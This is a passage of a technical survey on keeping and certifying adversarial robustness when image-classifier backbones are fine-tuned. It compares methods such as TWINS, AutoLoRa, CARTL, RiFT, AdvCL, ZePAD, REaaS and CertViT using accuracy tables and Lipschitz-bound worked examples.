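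## Fine-tuning methods designed to keep robustness

Clean fine-tuning destroys most inherited robustness, while adversarial fine-tuning gives good robustness but takes several times as much compute. Researchers have tried to improve on both by keeping part of the robust model fixed while the rest adapts. Some of these methods need no adversarial examples during fine-tuning. Others still need them but are designed to make better use of the robust backbone.

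### Keeping features close to the original

Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on clean images but penalised changes in the features. They adapted Learning without Forgetting, a technique that uses an old model's outputs to stop a network from losing what it has learned. Let g₀ be the robust backbone before fine-tuning and g the backbone during fine-tuning. For an image x with label y, the loss is

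CE(W g(x), y) + λ ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖₂

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the new task. The second, a distillation term, grows as the features move away from their original values. The training has three steps:

1. Run each training image through the robust backbone once and store its features.
2. Train only the head for 10,000 steps, much as RoLI does with adversarial examples.
3. Train the backbone and head together for another 10,000 steps, leaving the batch normalisation parameters unchanged.

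This takes little more compute than clean fine-tuning. However, the stored features are valid only for the exact images that produced them, so Shafahi and colleagues could not use random crops and flips, which usually improve accuracy.

The table shows their results for a robust CIFAR-100 backbone moved to CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

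| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that withstand the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% | 5.5% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% | 18.8% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% | 22.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% | 25.4% |
| Frozen backbone | 72.05% | 17.70% | 24.6% |

With λ at 0.005, the model had almost the same robust accuracy as with a frozen backbone and 7.3 points more clean accuracy. Its correct answers were slightly easier to attack, but there were more of them. With λ at 0.1, the results were close to those of the frozen backbone. The penalty is zero at the starting weights, so a large λ keeps the backbone close to them.

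The best λ depends on the task. When Shafahi and colleagues transferred a backbone from one half of the CIFAR-100 classes to the other, robust accuracy was 15.86% with the backbone frozen, 10.52% with a λ of 0.005, and 15.68% with a λ of 0.01. The λ of 0.01 also raised clean accuracy from 58.48% to 63.32%. Developers therefore need to attack several versions of the model to choose λ, even though training requires no attacks.

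The penalty compares the two backbones only on clean images, so it does not limit how far an attacker can move the new features. The triangle inequality shows what is missing:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x + δ)‖ + ‖g₀(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖ + ‖g₀(x) − g(x)‖

Robust pretraining keeps the middle term on the right-hand side small, and the penalty keeps the last term small. Nothing limits the first term, the difference between the two backbones on the attacked image.

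For example, suppose inputs and features are single numbers, the old backbone is g₀(x) = x, and every training input is a multiple of 0.1. The new backbone g(x) = x + sin(20πx) gives every training input the same feature as g₀, so the penalty is zero. But changing the input from 0 to 0.025 moves the old feature by 0.025 and the new one by 1.025. Real fine-tuning starts from g₀ and changes the weights gradually, so such a sharp difference is unlikely. This may explain why the penalty helps in practice.

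One remedy is to compare the backbones on attacked images too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *TWINS* while adversarially fine-tuning a robust ImageNet ResNet-50. Even after a search for the best λ, the penalty improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech256, it raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. They suspect that the penalty was too strong and made the new task harder to learn. (Embedding-matching for CLIP avoids this conflict because the encoder has no new task to learn.) Adding pretraining images to the fine-tuning data did not work any better.

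### Keeping the normalisation statistics

A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch. At test time it uses running averages, which can change during fine-tuning even when the backbone is frozen.

In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) adapted a robust CIFAR-10 network to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, by freezing the early layers and retraining the last six blocks on clean images. Robust accuracy was 3.88% when the running averages in the frozen layers could change and 9.22% when they kept their old values, with almost the same clean accuracy. But the old averages can suit the new images badly. In a transfer from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs, keeping them raised robust accuracy by 2 points but lowered clean accuracy from 93.02% to 89.29%.

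TWINS, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses both sets of statistics during adversarial fine-tuning. Two networks share all their weights except those in the batch normalisation layers. The frozen network normalises with the pretraining averages, and the adaptive network uses the current batch. Each training step has three parts:

1. Attack the images in the batch, using the adaptive network to compute the perturbations.
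2. Pass half of the attacked images through each network.
3. Add the two losses, with a weight λ on the frozen network's loss, and update the shared weights.

Only the adaptive network remains after training, so predictions take the same amount of compute as before. Splitting the batch also keeps the compute needed for training close to that of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues combined TWINS with standard adversarial training and with TRADES. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

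| Dataset | Adversarial training | With TWINS | TRADES | With TWINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77% / 48.46% | 91.24% / 49.81% | 87.06% / 50.31% | 86.61% / 51.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48% / 23.47% | 70.72% / 26.73% | 62.76% / 26.40% | 66.72% / 28.29% |
| Caltech256 | 75.90% / 43.85% | 76.86% / 43.69% | 69.70% / 43.39% | 71.12% / 41.77% |
| Birds | 65.74% / 22.82% | 68.09% / 22.33% | 58.92% / 22.21% | 60.72% / 22.68% |
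| Dogs | 60.09% / 12.30% | 64.98% / 14.37% | 59.99% / 12.05% | 60.58% / 13.36% |

On average, TWINS raised robust accuracy by 1.21 points when added to adversarial training and by 0.69 when added to TRADES, but it lowered robust accuracy in three of the ten comparisons. On Birds, adding TWINS to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 2.64 points under 10-step PGD but lowered it by 0.49 under AutoAttack, so the PGD result was misleading.

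Part of the gain seems to come from better optimisation rather than retained robustness. With ordinary batch normalisation, scaling up a layer's weights leaves its normalised output unchanged but shrinks the gradient. Fixed statistics remove this effect. Liu and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary adversarial training, TWINS had larger gradients without more relative noise, and its weights moved away from their pretrained values faster. Robust accuracy also dropped less towards the end of training. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the best and final checkpoints shrank from 2.86 points to 0.52.

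To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues replaced the pretraining statistics with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. Accuracy dropped, so the original statistics help. But this version still beat ordinary adversarial training in clean or robust accuracy on some datasets, including CIFAR-100 and Dogs.

Changing the backbone can improve robustness more than using TWINS. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-100, replacing the backbone pretrained at 4/255 with one pretrained at 8/255 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 23.47% to 27.71%. TWINS with the 4/255 backbone reached 26.73%. TWINS also depends on stored batch statistics, which most vision transformers lack because they use layer normalisation.

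### A separate branch for clean images

TRADES trains the same weights on a clean and an adversarial objective. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) found that the gradients of the two objectives had low cosine similarity, so they pointed in largely unrelated directions. With TWINS, which was more robust, the similarity was higher but still low.

AutoLoRa moves the clean objective into a separate low-rank branch. Let f be the main network, and f′ the same network with a low-rank correction added to the backbone's weights. With x̃ as the attacked version of x, the loss is

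λ₁ · CE(f′(x), y) + (1 − λ₁) · CE(f(x̃), y) + λ₂ · KL(f(x̃), f′(x))

The first term trains the correction on clean images without changing the backbone's weights. The second trains the main network on attacked images. The third brings the main network's output on an attacked image closer to the branch's output on the clean one, so clean images still affect the backbone indirectly. The two networks also share a head, so the separation is incomplete.

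AutoLoRa sets the weights of the terms to λ₁ = 1 − a and λ₂ = 6a, where a is the branch's accuracy on clean training images. At an accuracy of 60%, λ₁ is 0.4 and λ₂ is 3.6. The emphasis shifts from clean to attacked images as the branch improves. AutoLoRa also halves the learning rate when robust accuracy on a validation set stops improving. These rules replace the search for settings that TWINS needs on each dataset.

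The branch adds less than 5% to the number of trainable parameters, and the developer discards it after training. The ten-step attack in each training step still takes the most compute.

Xu and colleagues compared AutoLoRa with TWINS on six datasets, using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. AutoLoRa had higher AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 on every dataset with both networks, by an average of 1.2 points for each network. The largest gain was on Dogs with ResNet-50, from 14.41% to 17.44%. Its clean accuracy was lower in nine of the 12 comparisons, but never by more than 1.31 points. Xu and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test images, which probably inflates all the scores a little.

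AutoLoRa still needs a robust backbone. On a dataset of textures, the method's robust accuracy under 10-step PGD was 27.34% with a robust ResNet-18 and 9.63% with an ordinary one. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the figures were 32.71% and 27.21%, perhaps because CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and the texture dataset has only 2,760.

### Training only some layers

Retraining a few late layers on clean images can improve both clean and robust accuracy on a new task. Chen and colleagues saw this when they moved a robust network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose as they retrained the last few blocks, then fell as they retrained earlier blocks too. They attribute the initial rise to higher clean accuracy.

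Their method, CARTL, aims to let developers retrain more blocks before robustness falls. It prepares the frozen and trainable parts differently:

1. During adversarial pretraining, penalise the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its attacked version, at the layer where the frozen part will end.
2. During fine-tuning, freeze the layers up to that point and train the rest on clean images. Divide each trained layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, then multiply it by a constant β of at most 1.

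The pretraining penalty targets how far features move under attack, which Shafahi and colleagues' penalty does not address. The limit on singular values is meant to stop later layers from amplifying any remaining movement. Neither part needs adversarial examples from the new task.

The table shows what each part added in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255.

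| Method | Last 4 blocks | Last 6 blocks | Last 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 83.22% / 25.23% | 86.92% / 25.38% | 90.82% / 18.54% |
| With limited singular values | 83.72% / 26.29% | 86.87% / 27.95% | 90.92% / 29.97% |
| With the pretraining penalty too | 85.51% / 28.47% | 87.79% / 30.94% | 91.30% / 29.34% |

When eight blocks were retrained, limiting the singular values raised robust accuracy by 11.4 points without reducing clean accuracy. The pretraining penalty made little difference with eight blocks but helped when fewer were retrained.

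Chen and colleagues also tested four other transfers, and CARTL had the highest robust accuracy in each. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to traffic signs, CARTL scored 83.07% on clean images and 47.34% under attack, compared with 80.40% and 30.25% for ordinary retraining of the same blocks. Shafahi and colleagues' distillation method scored 70.34% and 15.85%. This method was the least robust in all four transfers, so retraining a few late blocks is a better first option for developers.

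The full method requires the developer to decide before pretraining how many blocks to retrain later. Someone who downloads a robust backbone can use only the second step, though with eight blocks that step alone did slightly better than the full method. CARTL's advantage in robustness almost disappeared when Chen and colleagues kept only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

Limiting the singular values in this way does not produce a certificate. Chen and colleagues turn each convolution into a matrix with one flattened filter per row and use the largest singular value of that matrix. With 3 × 3 filters, the convolution can stretch a change in its input by up to three times this value. With a β of 0.4, it could therefore stretch a change by a factor of 1.2, and the batch normalisation layers may increase this further.

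Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, go further and train a single layer. Their method, RiFT, looks for the layer whose weights matter least to robustness. If R is the loss under attack and θᵢ are the weights of layer i, the layer's criticality is

max over ‖Δθᵢ‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖θᵢ‖ of R(θ + Δθᵢ) − R(θ)

This is the most that the loss under attack can rise when the layer's weights change by up to 10% of their total length. The method then works as follows:

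1. Create adversarial examples once, and estimate each layer's criticality by searching for the most harmful change to its weights.
2. Fine-tune the least critical layer on clean images for ten epochs.
3. Average the old and new weights in different proportions. Choose the mixture with the best clean accuracy among those that lose no more than 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most harmful change to one layer lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points, while the same relative change to another layer lowered it by 53.03 points.

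Across three architectures and three datasets, RiFT raised clean accuracy by 0.48 to 2.53 points. Robust accuracy under 10-step PGD changed by no more than 0.1 points, partly because RiFT's last step rejects mixtures that lose more than that.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on clean versions of the dataset they had used for adversarial training, so their results do not show that RiFT works on a new task. The alternatives also reduced robustness only slightly in this setting. Fine-tuning every layer of the ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 81.46% to 83.56% and lowered robust accuracy from 53.63% to 52.66%. RiFT reached 83.44% and 53.65%, so choosing the right layer preserved about one point of robust accuracy. Fine-tuning the two least critical layers together removed that advantage, lowering robust accuracy to 52.47%. Each layer's criticality is calculated assuming all the others stay fixed,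 so it does not measure the effect of changing several at once.

### Preparing the backbone in advance

Developers can also design a backbone's pretraining so that simple fine-tuning works well later, as mixed-noise pretraining does for randomized smoothing. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes AdvCL, a method of this kind for contrastive learning on unlabelled images.

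Contrastive learning creates several altered versions, or views, of each image and gives them similar features. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the features of two views of one image, the loss for that pair is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, t is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, most of which come from other images. The loss falls when the two views become more alike relative to the rest.

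Earlier robust versions, including RoCL and ACL, attacked randomly cropped and recoloured views. An attacker would normally alter the whole image, so AdvCL attacks that instead. It uses four views of each image:

- two random crops with other ordinary changes, such as altered colours
- the whole image with an adversarial perturbation
- the high-frequency part of the image, which holds edges and fine texture

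AdvCL also trains the backbone on a classification task. A separate pretrained network computes features for the unlabelled images, and a clustering algorithm uses these features to sort the images into groups. Each image's group number serves as its pseudo-label. AdvCL trains the backbone adversarially to predict these pseudo-labels alongside the contrastive task.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with a new linear head, most of the benefit came from attacking the whole image. Attacking both crops gave 73.12% clean accuracy and 42.48% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Using two clean crops and an attacked whole image instead raised these to 80.17% and 50.19%. Adding the high-frequency view raised robust accuracy by only 0.26 points. Removing the pseudo-labels from the full method lowered clean accuracy by 3.12 points and robust accuracy by 1.56 points.

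The next table compares AdvCL with supervised adversarial pretraining and the two earlier contrastive methods. All pretraining and fine-tuning used CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Pretraining | Linear probing on clean images | Adversarial full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.77% / 44.40% / 42.22% | 79.86% / 49.89% / 46.19% |
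| RoCL | 79.90% / 39.54% / 28.38% | 81.01% / 51.35% / 47.88% |
| ACL | 77.88% / 42.87% / 39.13% | 82.19% / 52.82% / 49.27% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% / 50.45% / 42.57% | 83.62% / 52.77% / 49.77% |

With linear probing, AdvCL led supervised pretraining by six points under PGD but by only 0.35 under AutoAttack. It is therefore about as robust as supervised pretraining, and it is still useful because it needs no human labels during pretraining. After adversarial full fine-tuning, its advantage under AutoAttack was larger, at 3.58 points.

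Fan and colleagues also tested how well the backbones transferred to STL-10, another dataset with ten classes. With backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10 and linear probing, AdvCL had 25.74% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 22.26% for supervised pretraining, and its clean accuracy was nine points higher. With backbones pretrained on CIFAR-100, ACL was slightly more robust than AdvCL.

Fan and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning on clean images because they believed it could not preserve robustness. AdvCL therefore prepares a backbone for linear probing or adversarial fine-tuning, and there is no evidence that it preserves robustness when the backbone is later fine-tuned on clean images.

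### Attacks built on public backbones

The attacks on DINOv2 showed that one altered image can mislead several models built on the same public backbone. Some attacks apply the same perturbation to many images. According to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, these attacks can remain effective after a developer fine-tunes the model on private data.

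The defence in that paper, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders that learned through different self-supervised methods, and the defender adversarially fine-tunes both. The third trains from scratch on the defender's own clean images. Each encoder has its own head, and the final answer is a weighted average of the three sets of class probabilities. If mᵢ is the highest probability that branch i gives to any class, its weight is proportional to

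mᵢ · exp(3(mᵢ − 0.5))

A branch with a top probability of 0.95 therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as one with 0.6. The clean encoder is expected to be more confident on ordinary images, and the robust encoders on attacked ones.

The main tests use 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and an attack budget of 10/255. The table gives average clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. In the last column, the defender prepared the encoders on CIFAR-10 and trained only new heads for the other tasks.

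| New task | Undefended encoder | ZePAD prepared on the new task | ZePAD prepared on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 82.63% / 52.03% | 82.51% / 73.13% | 84.86% / 73.19% |
| Animals | 88.52% / 54.22% | 98.14% / 88.46% | 92.13% / 73.94% |
| Traffic signs | 79.18% / 17.22% | 94.51% / 74.93% | 83.30% / 55.00% |
| SVHN | 66.41% / 13.11% | 94.59% / 86.97% | 77.12% / 59.47% |

ZePAD's large gains in clean accuracy on SVHN and traffic signs are less surprising given that it adds an encoder trained on the new images, which the undefended model lacks. The "zero sacrifice" claim is true only on average. On CIFAR-10 itself, clean accuracy fell for four of the 11 encoders, by up to 3.83 points.

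ZePAD prepares its encoders once for several tasks, which could save training time for a developer with many models. However, in the paper's measurements, making predictions for a batch took about 30% longer and used 2.3 times as much memory.

Much of the protection comes from using encoders that the attacker did not target. In one test on the Animals dataset, accuracy under attack was 35.46% for an undefended encoder, 59.40% for three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.71% for the full defence. An attacker who targeted all three encoders together could remove some of this benefit.

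Testing that would require an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. The paper's white-box test gives the attacker both public encoders, but it uses existing encoder attacks, which do not target the combined answer. A stronger test would run PGD on the weighted average, with access to all three encoders and heads. ZePAD's scores should therefore not be compared with AutoAttack results for other methods.

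TWINS, AutoLoRa and AdvCL have been tested with AutoAttack, which is stricter than PGD. Each method produces a single ordinary network with no extra defence at test time, so AutoAttack, with access to all the weights, targets the whole model. The main results for distillation, CARTL and RiFT are less certain because they rest on PGD. In one of Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, distillation on clean CIFAR-100 images appeared to raise a robust CIFAR-100 model's accuracy under PGD from 22.76% to 24.31%, but under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy rose only from 23.16% to 23.17%.

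## Certificates that pass through a frozen encoder

Unlike the attack results above, a certificate is a proof about one network. Adapting that network to a new task changes some of its weights, and how much of the proof still holds depends on the kind of proof and which weights change.

### Why a proof lapses when the weights change

In bound propagation, the range computed for each neuron's output depends on all the weights before it. Suppose a one-neuron encoder computes h = 2x, and an attacker can move x anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Then h lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If the head gives the correct class a lead of h − 1.5, the lead is at least 0.3, which proves that the attacker can't change the answer.

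If fine-tuning changes the encoder to h = 3x, the range becomes 2.7 to 3.3. This does not overlap with the old range, so the old proof no longer applies to the network. The lead is now at least 1.2 and the model has become more robust, but showing this requires a new proof.

A developer who freezes the encoder and trains a new head can keep the range of 1.8 to 2.2 for the feature h and redo only the last step of the proof. If the new head gives the correct class a lead of 2.5 − h, the lead is again at least 0.3, with the worst case at h = 2.2. The range remains valid only if the running averages in the encoder's batch normalisation layers also stay fixed.

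Each of these limits applies to one image and one budget, so images from a new task need a new pass through the encoder. That pass requires the encoder's weights, which a company selling access to a model may not share. A Lipschitz constant is easier to share because it is a single number that covers every possible input.

### The composition rule

Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the encoder g in the ℓ2 norm, so that ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every input x and change δ. The margin condition of Nern and colleagues limits how much a given movement of the features can reduce the predicted class's lead. Combining the two, the lead of class y over class j after an attack is at least

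f(x)_y − f(x)_j − ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ · L · ‖δ‖₂

The prediction stays the same as long as this is positive for every rival class j. The certified radius is therefore at least

R = min over j ≠ y of [f(x)_y − f(x)_j] / (L · ‖W_y − W_j‖₂)

If L = 1, the lead is 0.6 and the two classes' weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the radius is 0.6 / (1 × 1.5) = 0.4. No change to the image with a Euclidean length below 0.4 can alter the predicted class. This radius is slightly smaller than the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

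A class other than the runner-up can set the radius. If a third class trails by 0.9 but its weight vector is at distance 3 from that of the predicted class, it reduces the radius to 0.3. The developer therefore has to check every other class, but this takes only one pass through the network and some arithmetic.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, gives a more general formula. In the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, including the head. If that constant is L times the largest singular value of W, the composition rule gives a radius at least as large as this one, because ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ is at most √2 times that singular value.

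### How a loose constant ruins the certificate

Finding the smallest valid L for a deep network is computationally hard, so most methods use an upper bound. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is its largest singular value.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using the product would reduce the radius in the worked case from 0.4 to 0.004.

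The bound can grow quickly with depth. If each of 50 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, the product is about 9,100. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, can double the bound at every block even if the block has a constant of 1. Chen and colleagues therefore replace these sums with averages in CARTL.

A large lead doesn't guarantee robustness when the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

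Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights computed from the same input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Replacing attention with a bounded version gives a finite constant, though not necessarily a useful one. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy at predicting internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The largest activation in that model was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so its actual behaviour was far from the worst case, but a certificate has to use the bound.

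An estimate of L that is too low is more dangerous, because it produces radii that are too large. The power method, a common way to estimate spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues checked the code of a well-known certifier and found it flawed. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded.

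### Changing a layer of the encoder

Under the product rule, changing one layer multiplies the bound by the ratio of the layer's new spectral norm to its old one. If fine-tuning raises one layer's norm from 1 to 3, the radius in the worked case falls from 0.4 to 0.13, assuming the lead stays the same. The lead will usually change too, so the developer has to recompute it from the new features.

Small corrections can add up across layers. A LoRA correction with a spectral norm of 0.1 raises the norm of a layer from 1 to at most 1.1. If 24 layers each receive such a correction, the bound can grow almost tenfold, and the radius falls to 0.04. Measured robustness may fall much less, since the corrections are unlikely to all amplify the same change to the image.

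Some networks can keep L = 1 even when all their weights change. Brau and colleagues describe layers that compute their weight matrix from freely trainable parameters θ. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential, is orthogonal for every θ, so the layer never stretches a change to its input. A developer could fine-tune θ on any data without changing L, but adding a LoRA correction to the finished matrix would remove the guarantee. Other methods rely on the training algorithm to keep the matrices orthogonal, so switching to an ordinary optimiser would break the constraint at the first step.

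Fine-tuning can leave small leads between classes, so a constant of 1 does not ensure a useful radius. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with this constant may give certificates that are correct but close to zero unless training also rewards large leads. Clean fine-tuning with an ordinary loss might therefore preserve L but lose most of the certified accuracy.

### REaaS

A provider and a user can share the work of certification without sharing the encoder's weights. In 2023, Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, showed how to do this for an encoder that runs as a cloud service. The name stands for "robust encoder as a service". The method works as follows:

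1. The provider pretrains an encoder and offers an interface that returns the features of any image.
2. The user requests the features of each training image once and trains a classifier on them.
3. For a test image, the user requests its features, classifies them and computes a feature-space radius R_F. The predicted class cannot change while the features move less than R_F.
4. The user sends the image and R_F to the provider's other interface, which returns an input-space radius R. No change to the image smaller than R can move the features by R_F or more.

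The user's classifier does not have to be linear. Qu and colleagues used one with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the composition rule above does not directly give R_F for it.

To find R, the provider looks for the largest r such that

max over ‖δ‖₂ < r of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ < R_F

Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep encoder, so the provider uses a binary search. It starts with a range from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint as r. A bound-propagation method called CROWN computes how far each feature could fall or rise under any change of that size. If feature i can change by between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, the total movement is at most

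√( Σᵢ max(Lᵢ², Uᵢ²) )

For example, if one feature can change by between −0.3 and 0.2 and another by between −0.1 and 0.4, the total change is at most √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If R_F is 0.6, this r is safe and the search continues in the upper half of the range. If the total is not below R_F, the search continues in the lower half. The search stops when the range is no wider than 0.001, after about 14 rounds, and returns the lower end, which is always safe, though the true limit may be higher. This method uses bounds that hold near the particular image, which are much tighter than the worst case over all images.

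#### Two ways to certify the classifier

The user can compute R_F by bound propagation through the classifier or by randomized smoothing. For smoothing, the user adds noise to the feature vector instead of the image, so the noisy copies never go to the provider.

In the experiments, REaaS took one request per training image and two per test image, compared with 25 and 100,000 for smoothing a model built on an ordinary encoder service. It also reduced the provider's computing time per test image from about 73 seconds to about one second.

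Splitting the proof at the features reduces the certified radius. With full access to the encoder, bound propagation gave an average radius of 0.157 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.138 for REaaS. The radius also fell by about a tenth on two other datasets. One reason is that R_F protects against feature movement in every direction, including directions that no change to the image can produce.

#### Pretraining for larger certificates

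Qu and colleagues also changed the pretraining to make the certificates larger. They added a penalty to the loss:

pretraining loss + λ · ‖T₁‖ₛ · ‖T₂‖ₛ · … · ‖Tₙ‖ₛ

Each ‖Tⱼ‖ₛ is the spectral norm of one layer, so the penalty is proportional to the product bound on L. The norms were estimated with ten steps of the power method. An underestimate does not invalidate the certificates, because they come from CROWN.

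The table compares encoders pretrained using MoCo (an ordinary contrastive method), RoCL, or MoCo plus the penalty. Each cell gives two average certified radii, the first from bound propagation and the second from smoothing. The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

| Pretraining data → new task | MoCo | RoCL | MoCo with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
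| Tiny-ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 0.012 / 0.020 | 0.016 / 0.024 | 0.138 / 0.171 |
| Tiny-ImageNet → SVHN | 0.009 / 0.011 | 0.015 / 0.014 | 0.258 / 0.275 |
| Tiny-ImageNet → STL-10 | 0.011 / 0.015 | 0.014 / 0.020 | 0.090 / 0.143 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 0.010 / 0.014 | 0.012 / 0.017 | 0.139 / 0.173 |
| STL-10 → SVHN | 0.006 / 0.007 | 0.009 / 0.012 | 0.272 / 0.278 |
| STL-10 → Tiny-ImageNet | 0.003 / 0.003 | 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.027 / 0.033 |

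The penalty made the average radius 8 to 45 times as large as with ordinary MoCo. The radii were smallest on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, where a classifier has many more classes to tell apart.

Adversarial pretraining helped very little. With supervised pretraining on Tiny-ImageNet and bound propagation on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 0.019 for an ordinary encoder, 0.035 for an adversarially trained one and 0.174 for one with the penalty. The adversarially trained encoder may still have been hard to attack, because Qu and colleagues compared certified radii, not accuracy under attack, and CROWN's bounds can be very loose for a network that is not trained to keep them tight. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from making robustness easier to prove.

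Even the best radii are small. An ℓ2 radius of 0.171 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees resistance to ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.8 brightness steps. The encoder was also tiny, with four convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and about 550,000 weights. The computation required for bound propagation grows with the cube of the number of neurons in the widest layer, so a modern backbone would need far more.

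The certified radius also depends on image size. With bound propagation, the average radius on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.138 to 0.303 when Qu and colleagues enlarged the images to 64 pixels a side and let the service shrink them back to 32. Shrinking an image also shrinks the attacker's change, so radii are comparable only at the same image size.

### Lowering the constant of a pretrained transformer

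Most public encoders had no such penalty during pretraining. Gupta and Verma (2023), in *CertViT*, tried to lower the Lipschitz bounds of finished vision transformers without training them again from scratch. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace standard attention with a version based on distances between vectors, which has a finite Lipschitz constant, and train the new attention layers while the rest stays frozen.
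2. Move every weight in a layer slightly towards zero, which lowers the layer's spectral norm.
3. Adjust the weights so that the layer's outputs on training images stay close to the original ones, and alternate this step with the previous one.
4. Fine-tune the whole network to recover some of the lost accuracy.

The CertViT paper applied its method to 14 transformers pretrained on ImageNet and tested their certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The table shows six of the 14.

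| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy, before → after | Lipschitz bound after | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 6 million | 63.0% → 57.9% | 10.9 | 21.7% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 6 million | 72.6% → 67.2% | 13.6 | 17.3% |
| ViT-Small/16 | 22 million | 74.2% → 69.2% | 72.9 | 0% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 81 million | 78.8% → 73.2% | 1,720 | 0% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 304 million | 82.6% → 77.8% | 1.7 billion | 0% |
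| Swin-Large | 196 million | 81.5% → 73.9% | 41 billion | 0% |

The reductions are enormous. The bound for ViT-Tiny was about 2 × 10²⁷ with the new attention layers but before the other steps. The full procedure lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 to 7.6 points across all 14 models. But only the two smallest models had any certified accuracy, which Gupta and Verma say is because the bound becomes looser as networks grow.

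The formula of Brau and colleagues shows why. To certify an image at 36/255, the top score must exceed the second by about 2.2 if the bound is 10.9, and by about 340 if it is 1,720. The larger models did gain a little measured robustness, with accuracy under PGD rising by 0.9 to 3.9 points across the 14 models. Gupta and Verma estimate spectral norms with the power method, so the true bounds may be slightly higher than the ones they report.

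CertViT works on finished weights, so a developer could in principle apply it after fine-tuning on a new task. But Gupta and Verma tested large pretrained models only on ImageNet, which was also the pretraining dataset.

### The certified encoders of 2025 and 2026

Networks designed from the start to have a small Lipschitz constant have grown much larger. Most earlier ones had under 100 million parameters, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained image classifiers with one and two billion parameters and a constant of 1. LipNeXt replaces attention and convolutions with orthogonal matrices and with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions in the image. Neither operation can make a change to its input larger.

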